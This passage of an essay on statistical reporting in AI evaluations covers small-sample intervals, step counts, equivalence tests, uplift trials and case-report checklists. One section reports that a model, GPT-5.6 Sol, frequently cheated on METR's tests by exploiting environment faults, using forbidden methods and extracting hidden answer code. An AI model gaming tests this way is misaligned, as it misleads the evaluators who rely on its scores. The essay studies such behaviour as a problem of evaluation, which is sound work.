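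The ability of ten runs to resolve a six-step difference depends on how much the runs varied. AISI's chart shows the best and worst runs, but the report gives no standard deviations. The averages can be used to estimate a minimum. Three Mythos Preview runs completed all 32 steps, so the other seven must have averaged about 18, only slightly more than Opus 4.6. The standard deviation across all ten was therefore at least about 7 steps. If the Opus 4.6 runs varied by the same amount, a standard test comparing steps would give p of about 0.07, compared with 0.21 for a test comparing completions. Counting steps makes better use of the runs but may still not resolve the difference.

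Steps in the same run depend on one another, so ten runs do not give 320 independent results. A count also credits an easy step as much as one that stops most runs. Knowing where a run stopped can still prevent a mistaken conclusion. Mythos Preview did not complete AISI's other range, Cooling Tower, which simulates an attack on industrial equipment. AISI points out that the model got stuck in the ordinary computer systems, so its failure doesn't necessarily show that it is bad at attacking the equipment.

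Even transcripts of successful runs contain information that a score leaves out. When a benchmark is saturated, the best models solve nearly all of it, so its scores can no longer separate them. *Evaluating Model Capabilities After Benchmark Saturation* (2026) took questions that the three strongest models from the previous half-year had all solved, collected newer models' correct solutions to them, and tested whether those solutions could be used to predict each newer model's capability on the remaining, harder questions.

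The best method had a language model compare pairs of transcripts, using earlier models of known capability as reference points. Its mean squared error was 0.26 (95% interval 0.18 to 0.34), compared with 1.37 for a baseline that used only the saturated scores. Its estimates were typically off by about 0.5 units on the researchers' capability scale, while the baseline's were off by about 1.2. Three other methods had errors between 0.86 and 1.01, and none was significantly better than the baseline.

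The baseline was easy to beat because it assumed that every new model would have the average capability of models from the previous six months. A baseline that assumed continued progress would have been a harder test. When the researchers tested each subject separately, the improvement was significant only in coding and cybersecurity, not in science or mathematics.

The method failed badly on models trained to reason at length before answering, which developers introduced in early 2025. For mathematics, its error was 6.20 for these models, compared with 0.24 for other models released at the time, and it underestimated every reasoning model. A relationship between transcripts and capability that is accurate for one generation of models can therefore be misleading if the next generation works differently.

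### When an intermediate step misleads

Success at individual steps can be common while success at the whole task is rare. In *Multi-step SWE* (2026), a benchmark in which coding agents keep building on their own earlier work, Claude Opus 5.5 passed 56.8% of steps but passed every step in only 18.5% of its attempts. An agent could improve at several steps and still fail the whole task just as often if one difficult step remained. The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial (CAST) is a more serious warning, because the drugs it tested suppressed extra heartbeats but increased deaths.

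Other differences in how agents work may have little effect on the outcome. *What Resolve Rate Hides* (2026) compared coding agents on 500 tasks. Codex typically made 41 tool calls per task and Claude Code made 25, yet Codex solved 78.4% of the tasks and Claude Code solved 77.4%. A difference in tool calls would be easy to detect, but it would not show that either agent was better at solving the tasks.

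An agent may also compensate for a missing step. Suppose the agent takes the step immediately in 18 of 20 continuations when it can see the note and in only 3 of 20 when the note is hidden, but in most of the other 17 it finds the answer later in the documentation. The note then has a large effect on the next step but little effect on success. *Causal Attribution for Agentic Decisions* (2026) notes that a step may also have almost no direct effect on the outcome but a large total effect, because it changes what the agent chooses to do later. A test that looked only at the agent's next command could miss a note like this. Recording both the next step and the final outcome of every continuation would reveal either pattern.

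Evaluators sometimes estimate a task's success rate by testing its stages separately and multiplying the results. This can make rare successes easier to measure, but Højmark et al. (2024), in *Analyzing Probabilistic Methods for Evaluating Agent Capabilities*, found that the method underestimated the true rate on many realistic tasks. Suppose 30% of runs start with an approach that passes both stages of a task, and all other runs fail both. Each stage tested separately has a 30% success rate, so multiplying gives 9%, but the true rate is 30%.

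*Clean Sheets and Checkpoints* (Yanambaka Venkata, McBride and colleagues, 2026) gives the conditions under which tests of separate stages can put an upper limit on the risk of a dangerous task. The agent must have no way to skip or bypass a stage, and its chance of passing a stage must never be higher in real use than it was from the state the evaluator prepared. The tests cannot check the second condition.

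The conclusion also depends on whether the agent loses its progress after a failure. Suppose a task has four stages and an agent fails all ten tests of each. If those conditions hold, these results can support the claim, with 97.5% confidence, that the agent has at most a 1% chance of completing the task. The claim covers up to 169 stage attempts if every failure sends the agent back to the beginning, but only 10 if the agent keeps its progress.

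The choice of step can also bias the result. If an evaluator compares successful and failed runs on many steps, a large difference can easily appear at one of them by chance. The evaluator can use existing runs to choose a step, but should then measure its effect in new runs. In the notes example, the evaluator used the original transcript to choose the step and only the 40 new continuations to estimate the effect of 60 points.

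## Reporting an effect that the sample cannot resolve

Even if the continuations clearly show what the note did in one run, the evaluator still has to report the original experiment, in which the agent solved the task in 3 of 10 runs with the notes file and in 0 of 10 without it. One mistake is to write that notes made no significant difference, which most readers will take to mean that notes don't help. The opposite mistake is to lead with the transcript and write that notes enabled the agent to solve the task, because a good explanation of one run can't establish a difference that the twenty runs didn't.

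The data support neither statement, because the 95% interval for the difference in success rates runs from about −4 to +60 percentage points. The report has to leave open the possibility of no effect and that of a very large one, and still state what the explained run established.

### Why significant results from small samples are too large

Repeating the small experiment until it gives a significant result would not help, because with ten runs in each arm only a gap of at least 50 points can be significant. Suppose the true success rates are 30% with the file and 10% without it, a gain of 20 points. About 6% of such experiments would give a significant result, and the average gain in those would be about 55 points. With 100 runs in each arm, more than 90% of experiments would be significant, and the average gain in those would be about 21 points.

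If evaluators published every experiment, the average reported gain would be the true gain of 20 points. Publishing only the larger gains exaggerates the effect, even if the selection doesn't depend on a p-value. An evaluator who published only gaps of 30 points or more, significant or not, would report about 38 points on average. If the evaluator in the notes example would not have reported one success against none, the observed 30 points is probably too high as well.

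*Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (Kelly, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2026) recommends reporting the size of an effect with its interval instead of just whether it is significant. The guidelines are for trials that measure how access to AI changes human performance, but this advice applies equally to agents. They also set a stricter p-value threshold of 0.005 for novel causal claims. In a small experiment, that threshold would make the exaggeration worse, because with ten runs in each arm only gaps of 70 points or more could pass. It makes sense only with a larger sample, and the guidelines list underpowered designs among the threats to a trial's conclusions.

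An evaluator who has found a promising gap can get an unbiased estimate of its size by repeating the experiment with new runs, setting the number of runs in advance, and reporting the result whatever it is.

### A laboratory trial with nine completions

A large trial can have the same problem if the outcome is rare. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) tested whether large language models (LLMs) help beginners with laboratory work relevant to biological weapons. Over eight weeks in the summer of 2025, 153 people with very little laboratory experience worked alone on tasks that together model the production of a virus from a known genetic sequence. The researchers randomly assigned 77 people to use LLMs and the internet, and 76 to use only the internet.

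The preregistered main endpoint was completing the three core tasks. Four people (5.2%) did so with language models, compared with five (6.6%) without. The ratio of the two rates is 0.79, with a 95% interval from 0.24 to 2.62. The reported one-sided p-value of 0.759 means that if the models made no difference, the group using them would do at least this well about 76% of the time.

Hong and colleagues planned the trial on the assumption that 18.8% of people would finish without language models and 40.4% with them. A 95% interval for the difference in completion rates runs from about −10 to +7 points, which rules out a gain that large but not a doubling of the completion rate. The planned gain was also slightly more than a doubling, but it started from a higher rate. Doubling the 6.6% observed without models would add less than 7 points, which this trial was too small to detect reliably. They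 calculate that at the observed completion rate they had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success, and a 73% chance of detecting a tripling.

A non-significant result from such a trial is weak evidence against an effect. The trial would miss a doubling of the odds 64% of the time, and it would find no significant improvement at least 95% of the time if the models had no effect. A reader who had thought these two possibilities equally likely should now give the doubling a probability of about 40%. If the comparison is between a tripling of the odds and no effect, the tripling gets about 22%.

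Because so few people finished, the researchers added an analysis after the fact that pooled all five tasks, including a preliminary pipetting exercise and a final measurement. It uses a Bayesian model, which estimates how probable each size of effect is, given the data and the model's assumptions. For a "typical" task of this sort, it estimates that access to language models multiplies the success rate by 1.42, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62 and an 85.5% probability that the true figure is above 1. For completing the three core tasks the estimate is 1.32, with an interval from 0.69 to 2.35. (The main endpoint's interval also ends at 2.62, but only by coincidence.)

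Slightly fewer people finished the core tasks with language models than without them, but the estimated ratio of success rates is above 1 because the statistical model uses results from individual tasks. The group with language models had the higher success rate on four of the five. Pooling is a reasonable way to use scarce data, but it assumes that the effects are similar across tasks. The researchers also chose this analysis after learning how few people had finished. A fair summary would be that language models probably helped somewhat, but may have made no difference or more than doubled the success rate. Reporting "a 1.4-fold increase" without the interval would leave out that uncertainty.

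Hong and colleagues are less careful about cell culture, one of the core tasks. They write in their discussion that access to language models improved performance on it. Among everyone assigned, 68.8% succeeded with language models and 55.3% without (one-sided p = 0.059). The p-value falls to 0.025 if the comparison includes only people who attended at least 35 of the 39 sessions. But dropping out may depend on how the work is going, so random assignment no longer guarantees that the two groups are alike. People with language models also succeeded about six days sooner. These results are good reason to expect a benefit in cell culture, but the researchers also tested several other outcomes and did not adjust the claim for that.

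The trial gives more information about partial progress than about completion. For 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked, a larger share of participants reached the step with language models than without them. This does not show that more people would eventually finish, just as counting an agent's steps does not show that it would finish its task.

The models in the trial are now old. Participants began with systems such as OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and Google's Gemini 2.5, and got GPT-5 only about two weeks before the trial ended. They had four hours of training in using language models, and 40% of those with access never uploaded an image. Hong and colleagues warn that their results may not be suitable as a worst-case estimate. The trial therefore cannot show whether a 2026 model is safe or dangerous.

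Other studies of this kind have the same difficulty. For *RCTs & Human Uplift Studies*, Paskov, Wei and colleagues (2026) interviewed 16 researchers who had run studies of how AI affects human performance. The median study had 110 participants, fewer than the laboratory trial. One researcher complained that people confuse how well users do a task with AI now and how well they would do it after a model's release, once they had spent a few years getting better at using AI. A trial measures current performance, but safety decisions usually depend on how people would perform later.

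### Showing that an effect is too small to matter

An evaluator needs an equivalence test to claim that an effect is absent or negligible. The evaluator first sets a margin, which is the smallest effect of interest, and then tries to reject the hypothesis that the true effect is at least that large. This takes two one-sided tests, one for a gain as large as the margin and one for a loss as large. If each test has a 5% error rate, this is the same as checking whether the whole 90% confidence interval for the effect lies inside the margin.

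Combining this check with an ordinary significance test gives four possible results. The table uses a margin of 10 percentage points and, for simplicity, 95% intervals throughout, which is slightly stricter than the standard procedure.

| Comparison | Interval for the difference | Significant? | Within the margin? | What to report |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Notes file, 10 runs per arm | −4 to +60 | No | No | Unresolved |
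| Failure rates of two models on the flight-delay task, 156 runs each | −1 to +9 | No | Yes | Any difference is too small to matter |
| An invented experiment with thousands of runs | +2 to +6 | Yes | Yes | A real effect, but too small to matter |
| Real or placebo note, 20 continuations each | +30 to +77 | Yes | No | A real effect, large enough to matter |

Showing that an effect is too small to matter takes many runs. If the agent's true success rate were 20% both with and without the file, an evaluator would need about 274 runs in each arm for an 80% chance of showing that the difference was under 10 percentage points. A 20-point margin would reduce this to about 69. If only a gain would matter, for example when the concern is that a tool makes an attack easier, the evaluator needs only one of the two one-sided tests, and a 10-point margin requires about 198 runs in each arm.

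The evaluator has to choose a margin that reflects the decision, and do so before seeing the data, since almost any result looks negligible against a generous enough margin. In the laboratory trial, a margin of 10 percentage points would support the conclusion that language models gave no important help with the core tasks, but the result would be inconclusive if the margin were a doubling of the success rate. If 1,000 people attempted the work, doubling a 6.6% success rate would mean 66 more successes. No statistical test can determine whether that increase matters, because it depends on how many people would try and how much harm one success could do.

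### When the number depends on the scoring rule

An interval covers chance variation under one way of scoring the runs. If the evaluators are unsure how to score them, the true uncertainty can be much larger.

METR (2026) ran into this problem with GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model. METR was trying to estimate the model's 50% time horizon, which is the length of software task, measured by how long it takes a skilled person, that the model completes half the time. But the model often cheated, by exploiting faults in the test environment or using methods the task forbade. In one task it extracted hidden source code that revealed the expected answer. METR detected cheating more often than with any other public model it had tested in the same harness. The estimate depends heavily on how METR counts those attempts:

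| Treatment of cheating attempts | Estimated time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failures (METR's standard method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as successes | More than 270 hours | Not given |

Each way of handling the cheating attempts could bias the estimate. Counting them as failures understates the model's ability if it could have solved some of those tasks honestly. Counting them as successes credits the model with work it didn't do. Discarding them overstates ability if the model cheated mostly on tasks it couldn't otherwise solve. Discarding them also left METR with no data for several of the long tasks that would have been most informative, so the interval extends to more than five years of full-time work.

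Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn't measure it* notes that an estimate of 11.3 hours would put the model roughly level with Claude Opus 4.6 and behind Claude Mythos. Counting the cheating attempts as successes raises the estimate more than twentyfold, so even the model's rank depends on the scoring rule.

METR published all three estimates and said it considered none of them robust measurements. This was much more informative than publishing the standard estimate alone, which would have led readers to take 40 hours as a reasonable upper limit even though both of the other estimates are higher. More runs of the same tasks would have narrowed each interval without showing which scoring rule was right. To determine that, METR would need tasks on which the model couldn't cheat, or a way to find out how the model would have done without cheating.

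The same approach works for much smaller experiments. If the agent in one of the three successful runs with notes had found the answer in a test file, the evaluator could report 3 successes in 10 under the original rule, 2 in 10 if that run counts as a failure, and 2 in 9 if it is excluded. If the conclusion depends on the rule, the evaluator should say so next to the number.

### Acting on a risk that nobody has ruled out

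Developers and regulators sometimes have to decide before anyone can resolve an effect. They can take precautions because tests "cannot rule out" a dangerous capability, without claiming that the model has it. Whether a precaution is justified depends on how bad it would be to take it unnecessarily and how bad it would be to omit it when it was needed. If the harm it would prevent is 100 times as bad as the burden it imposes, it is worth taking whenever the probability of the harm is above 1%. A 5% probability would therefore justify the precaution, even though it would be far too low to support the claim that the model is dangerous.

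OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) states that the company is "treating" the three GPT-5.6 models as High capability in cybersecurity and in biological and chemical risk, under its framework for managing dangerous capabilities. "Treating" describes a decision about safeguards, and the word would be accurate whether a model had demonstrated the capability or its developer had been unable to rule it out. Reports that use such wording should specify which case applies so that readers don't mistake a precaution for a measurement.

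A serious objection to this way of deciding is that it makes weak evidence decisive. Ten runs without an incident are compatible with an incident rate of up to 31%, while 100 such runs lower the limit to 3.6%. An evaluator who tests less therefore has a stronger case for restrictions, because less has been ruled out. No number of runs brings the limit to zero, so the restrictions might never end. People could also use the phrase to justify restrictions against any untested harm.

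Summerfield and colleagues object to using high stakes as a reason to relax the standard of evidence, but precautions can be justified without relaxing it. Two people can agree that the incident rate is between 0% and 31% and still disagree about whether to release the model, because they disagree about how bad an incident would be. The stakes should affect how high a rate they will tolerate, but not their estimate of the rate.

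A decision based on "cannot rule out" is easier to defend if the decision-maker says in advance what would reverse it. For example, a developer might commit to lifting a restriction once tests show the incident rate is below 1%. With the same 95% intervals, that would take about 370 independent runs without an incident. The developer then has a reason to test more, and everyone else can see when the restriction should end.

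The decision-maker also needs a reason to worry about this harm rather than the many others that nobody has ruled out. A verified episode can provide one by showing that the harm, or an early stage of it, has already occurred under known conditions. The episode's mechanism may also suggest which safeguard would interrupt the harm. Without an episode or a plausible mechanism, "we cannot rule it out" may mean only that nobody has looked.

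An unsettled measurement does not always call for a precaution. METR had no reliable time horizon for GPT-5.6 Sol, but it judged from other benchmark scores and the long-term trend in AI capabilities that the model could not fully automate AI research and did not reach OpenAI's Critical threshold for self-improvement. This use of indirect evidence is reasonable, but the scores came from OpenAI, and a trend can't reveal a model that departs from it. OpenAI also had to approve METR's post before publication. METR says this changed none of its conclusions, but acknowledges that OpenAI could legally have blocked any that relied on confidential information.

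### Reporting rules for single cases

Medicine has had reporting rules for single cases for some time, partly because it depends on so many of them. When Aronson called for guidelines in 2003, he had found that about a third of the 3,252 citations in an annual review of adverse drug reactions were to anecdotal reports. Abanades and Farré (*Guidelines for anecdotes might include more information*, 2003) supported his proposal but wanted reports to list everything the patient was taking, including over-the-counter medicines and herbal treatments. The equivalent in an AI case report would be a list of everything the agent could read or use, since a rival explanation may lie in a file nobody thought to mention.

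Several sets of guidelines followed. Kelly et al. (2009) wrote guidelines for publishing reports of adverse events, and two professional societies urged journals to adopt them. The best known are the CARE guidelines of 2013, a 13-item checklist for medical case reports. According to *Case reports in medical education*, the checklist is meant to make reports precise, complete and transparent. Some years later, Aronson proposed another checklist in *Toward standardized reporting of drug interactions* and noted that the quality of anecdotal reports "has not been uniformly high".

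Jeong (2026), in *M-CARE*, adapts this approach to AI models. An M-CARE report has 13 sections, which include the identity of the model and its instructions, how the observer obtained the data, the findings, a diagnosis and other possible diagnoses. There is also a section for the model's own account of its behaviour. Every report gives its level of evidence:

1. self-reports and anecdotes
2. structured observation with partial controls
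3. a controlled experiment that changes one variable
4. a controlled experiment that another research group has replicated

Requiring rival explanations and a level of evidence improves on the usual anecdote. But none of the 13 sections is specifically for how many episodes the observer searched or how they chose the case, and a reader can't weigh a striking episode without that information. Summerfield and colleagues' much shorter rule, to give the frequency and circumstances of the behaviour with every example, provides part of it. That rule doesn't cover what caused the episode, so a good report needs both the 13 sections and the rule.

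Jeong's 20 cases are much weaker than the format. Eight are self-reports by a single agent on a social platform, and Jeong accepts that four of the conditions diagnosed in that agent may be aspects of one pattern. Eleven cases are at the second level, one is at the third, and none are at the fourth. One research group documented all 20. Jeong acknowledges these limits, but some of the conclusions go beyond them.

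In one case, the agent reported that it had received 76 ambiguous instructions in 30 days and had never asked for clarification. Jeong attributes this to training that rewards models for seeming competent, though no experiment varied the training. After someone told the agent to ask questions, it reported ten days without rework, and Jeong concludes that the condition is "readily treatable". The agent's own figures imply about seven cases of rework in the first 30 days, or two to three per ten days. At that rate, about 9% of ten-day periods would have no rework even if the new instruction had no effect.

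The one case at the third level is a controlled experiment with Claude Haiku 4.5. Two copies of the model played a game in which each player repeatedly chooses whether to cooperate with the other or betray it. Without special instructions, they cooperated in about 95% of rounds. When Jeong told one copy to be aggressive and win, and the other to be careful and never lose, cooperation fell to about 20%. Each condition had only ten games, but a change this large is unlikely to be due to chance. It is less clear that the change should be called a disorder. Neither instruction mentioned betrayal, but a model that plays competitively when told to win may simply be following instructions.

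Jeong also concludes that such instructions often make performance worse, but the samples are far too small to show this. In Codenames, a word-guessing game, aggressive instructions led to the worst possible guess in three of ten games, compared with two of ten otherwise. In Avalon, a game of hidden roles, the instructed player's side won 60% of games instead of 70%, a difference of one game if there were also ten games per condition. Medical vocabulary makes these differences sound established, much as a vivid transcript does in the notes example.

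Jeong also concludes that instructions have less influence in more complex games, based on an index of how much behaviour changed in each of five games. The measured changes for Avalon, Codenames and chess were 0.22, 0.22 and 0.24, which Jeong rescaled to 0.58, 0.35 and 0.10. The order of those three games therefore comes from the rescaling, not the measured changes. Jeong warns against comparing the index values as exact quantities, but calls their order robust.

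### What a single-case report should state

The rules from medicine and AI research, together with the problems of small samples, suggest a short list. A report that bases a claim on one episode should state:

- how many runs the evaluators made in each condition, how many transcripts they searched, and whether people or a model did the searching
- how they chose the episode, and how many others showed the same behaviour
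- the results of all the runs, with an interval for any difference, even if the difference is unresolved or depends on the scoring rule
- what they did to test the cause, how many reruns they made with and without the change, and how they checked that the restored runs matched the original
- the conditions, including the model version, harness, prompt, tools, budget, any human help and any other information the agent could have used
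- the main rival explanations, and the evidence for or against each
- the claim, with its limit in the same sentence

The limit belongs in the same sentence as the claim because readers often quote a claim without its caveats. Summerfield and colleagues describe a widely cited blog post on whether models can tell that they are being evaluated. The post opened with a warning that its analysis was less rigorous than a published paper. They commend the warning, but note that such warnings do not prevent others from citing the work as firmer evidence than it is.

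In the notes example, an evaluator who was impressed by the transcript might write:

> Access to notes gives the agent a capability it otherwise lacks. It failed every time without notes, but when it had them it recognised the missing step and solved the task, as the transcript clearly shows. Memory is therefore a decisive factor in agent performance on hard tasks.

Ten failures do not show that the agent lacks the capability. The phrase "with notes" hides seven failures, and one task cannot support a conclusion about hard tasks in general. The paragraph also leaves out who wrote the note and why the evaluator picked this transcript. Suppose that the evaluator wrote the notes, read all twenty transcripts and found that the agent had also opened the file in four of the failed runs. With the results of the 40 continuations, the paragraph could become:

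> The agent solved this task in 3 of 10 runs with a notes file and in 0 of 10 without one (difference 30 points, 95% interval −4 to +60). These runs are too few to show whether the file raises the success rate, since the interval includes both no effect and a very large one. We wrote the notes, and one contains a step needed for the usual solution. We read all 20 transcripts and describe the clearest of the three successes, in which the agent got stuck, opened the file and carried out that step. To test whether the note mattered, we restored this run to the point before the agent opened the file. From there the agent finished the task in 14 of 20 continuations with the real note and in 2 of 20 with an unrelated note of the same length (difference 60 points, interval 30 to 77). Unedited continuations matched the original run's success rate as far as we could measure. The note therefore made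 success more likely from that point in this run, though the agent sometimes succeeded without it. The agent also opened the file in four of the seven failed runs that had one, so access to the note was not always enough. We tested one task with one model version and one harness.

The new version is much longer, and many readers will see only a summary. The summary can still give both the finding and its limit in one sentence: "A note helped the agent from one point in one run, but twenty runs were too few to show whether notes raise its success rate on this task."
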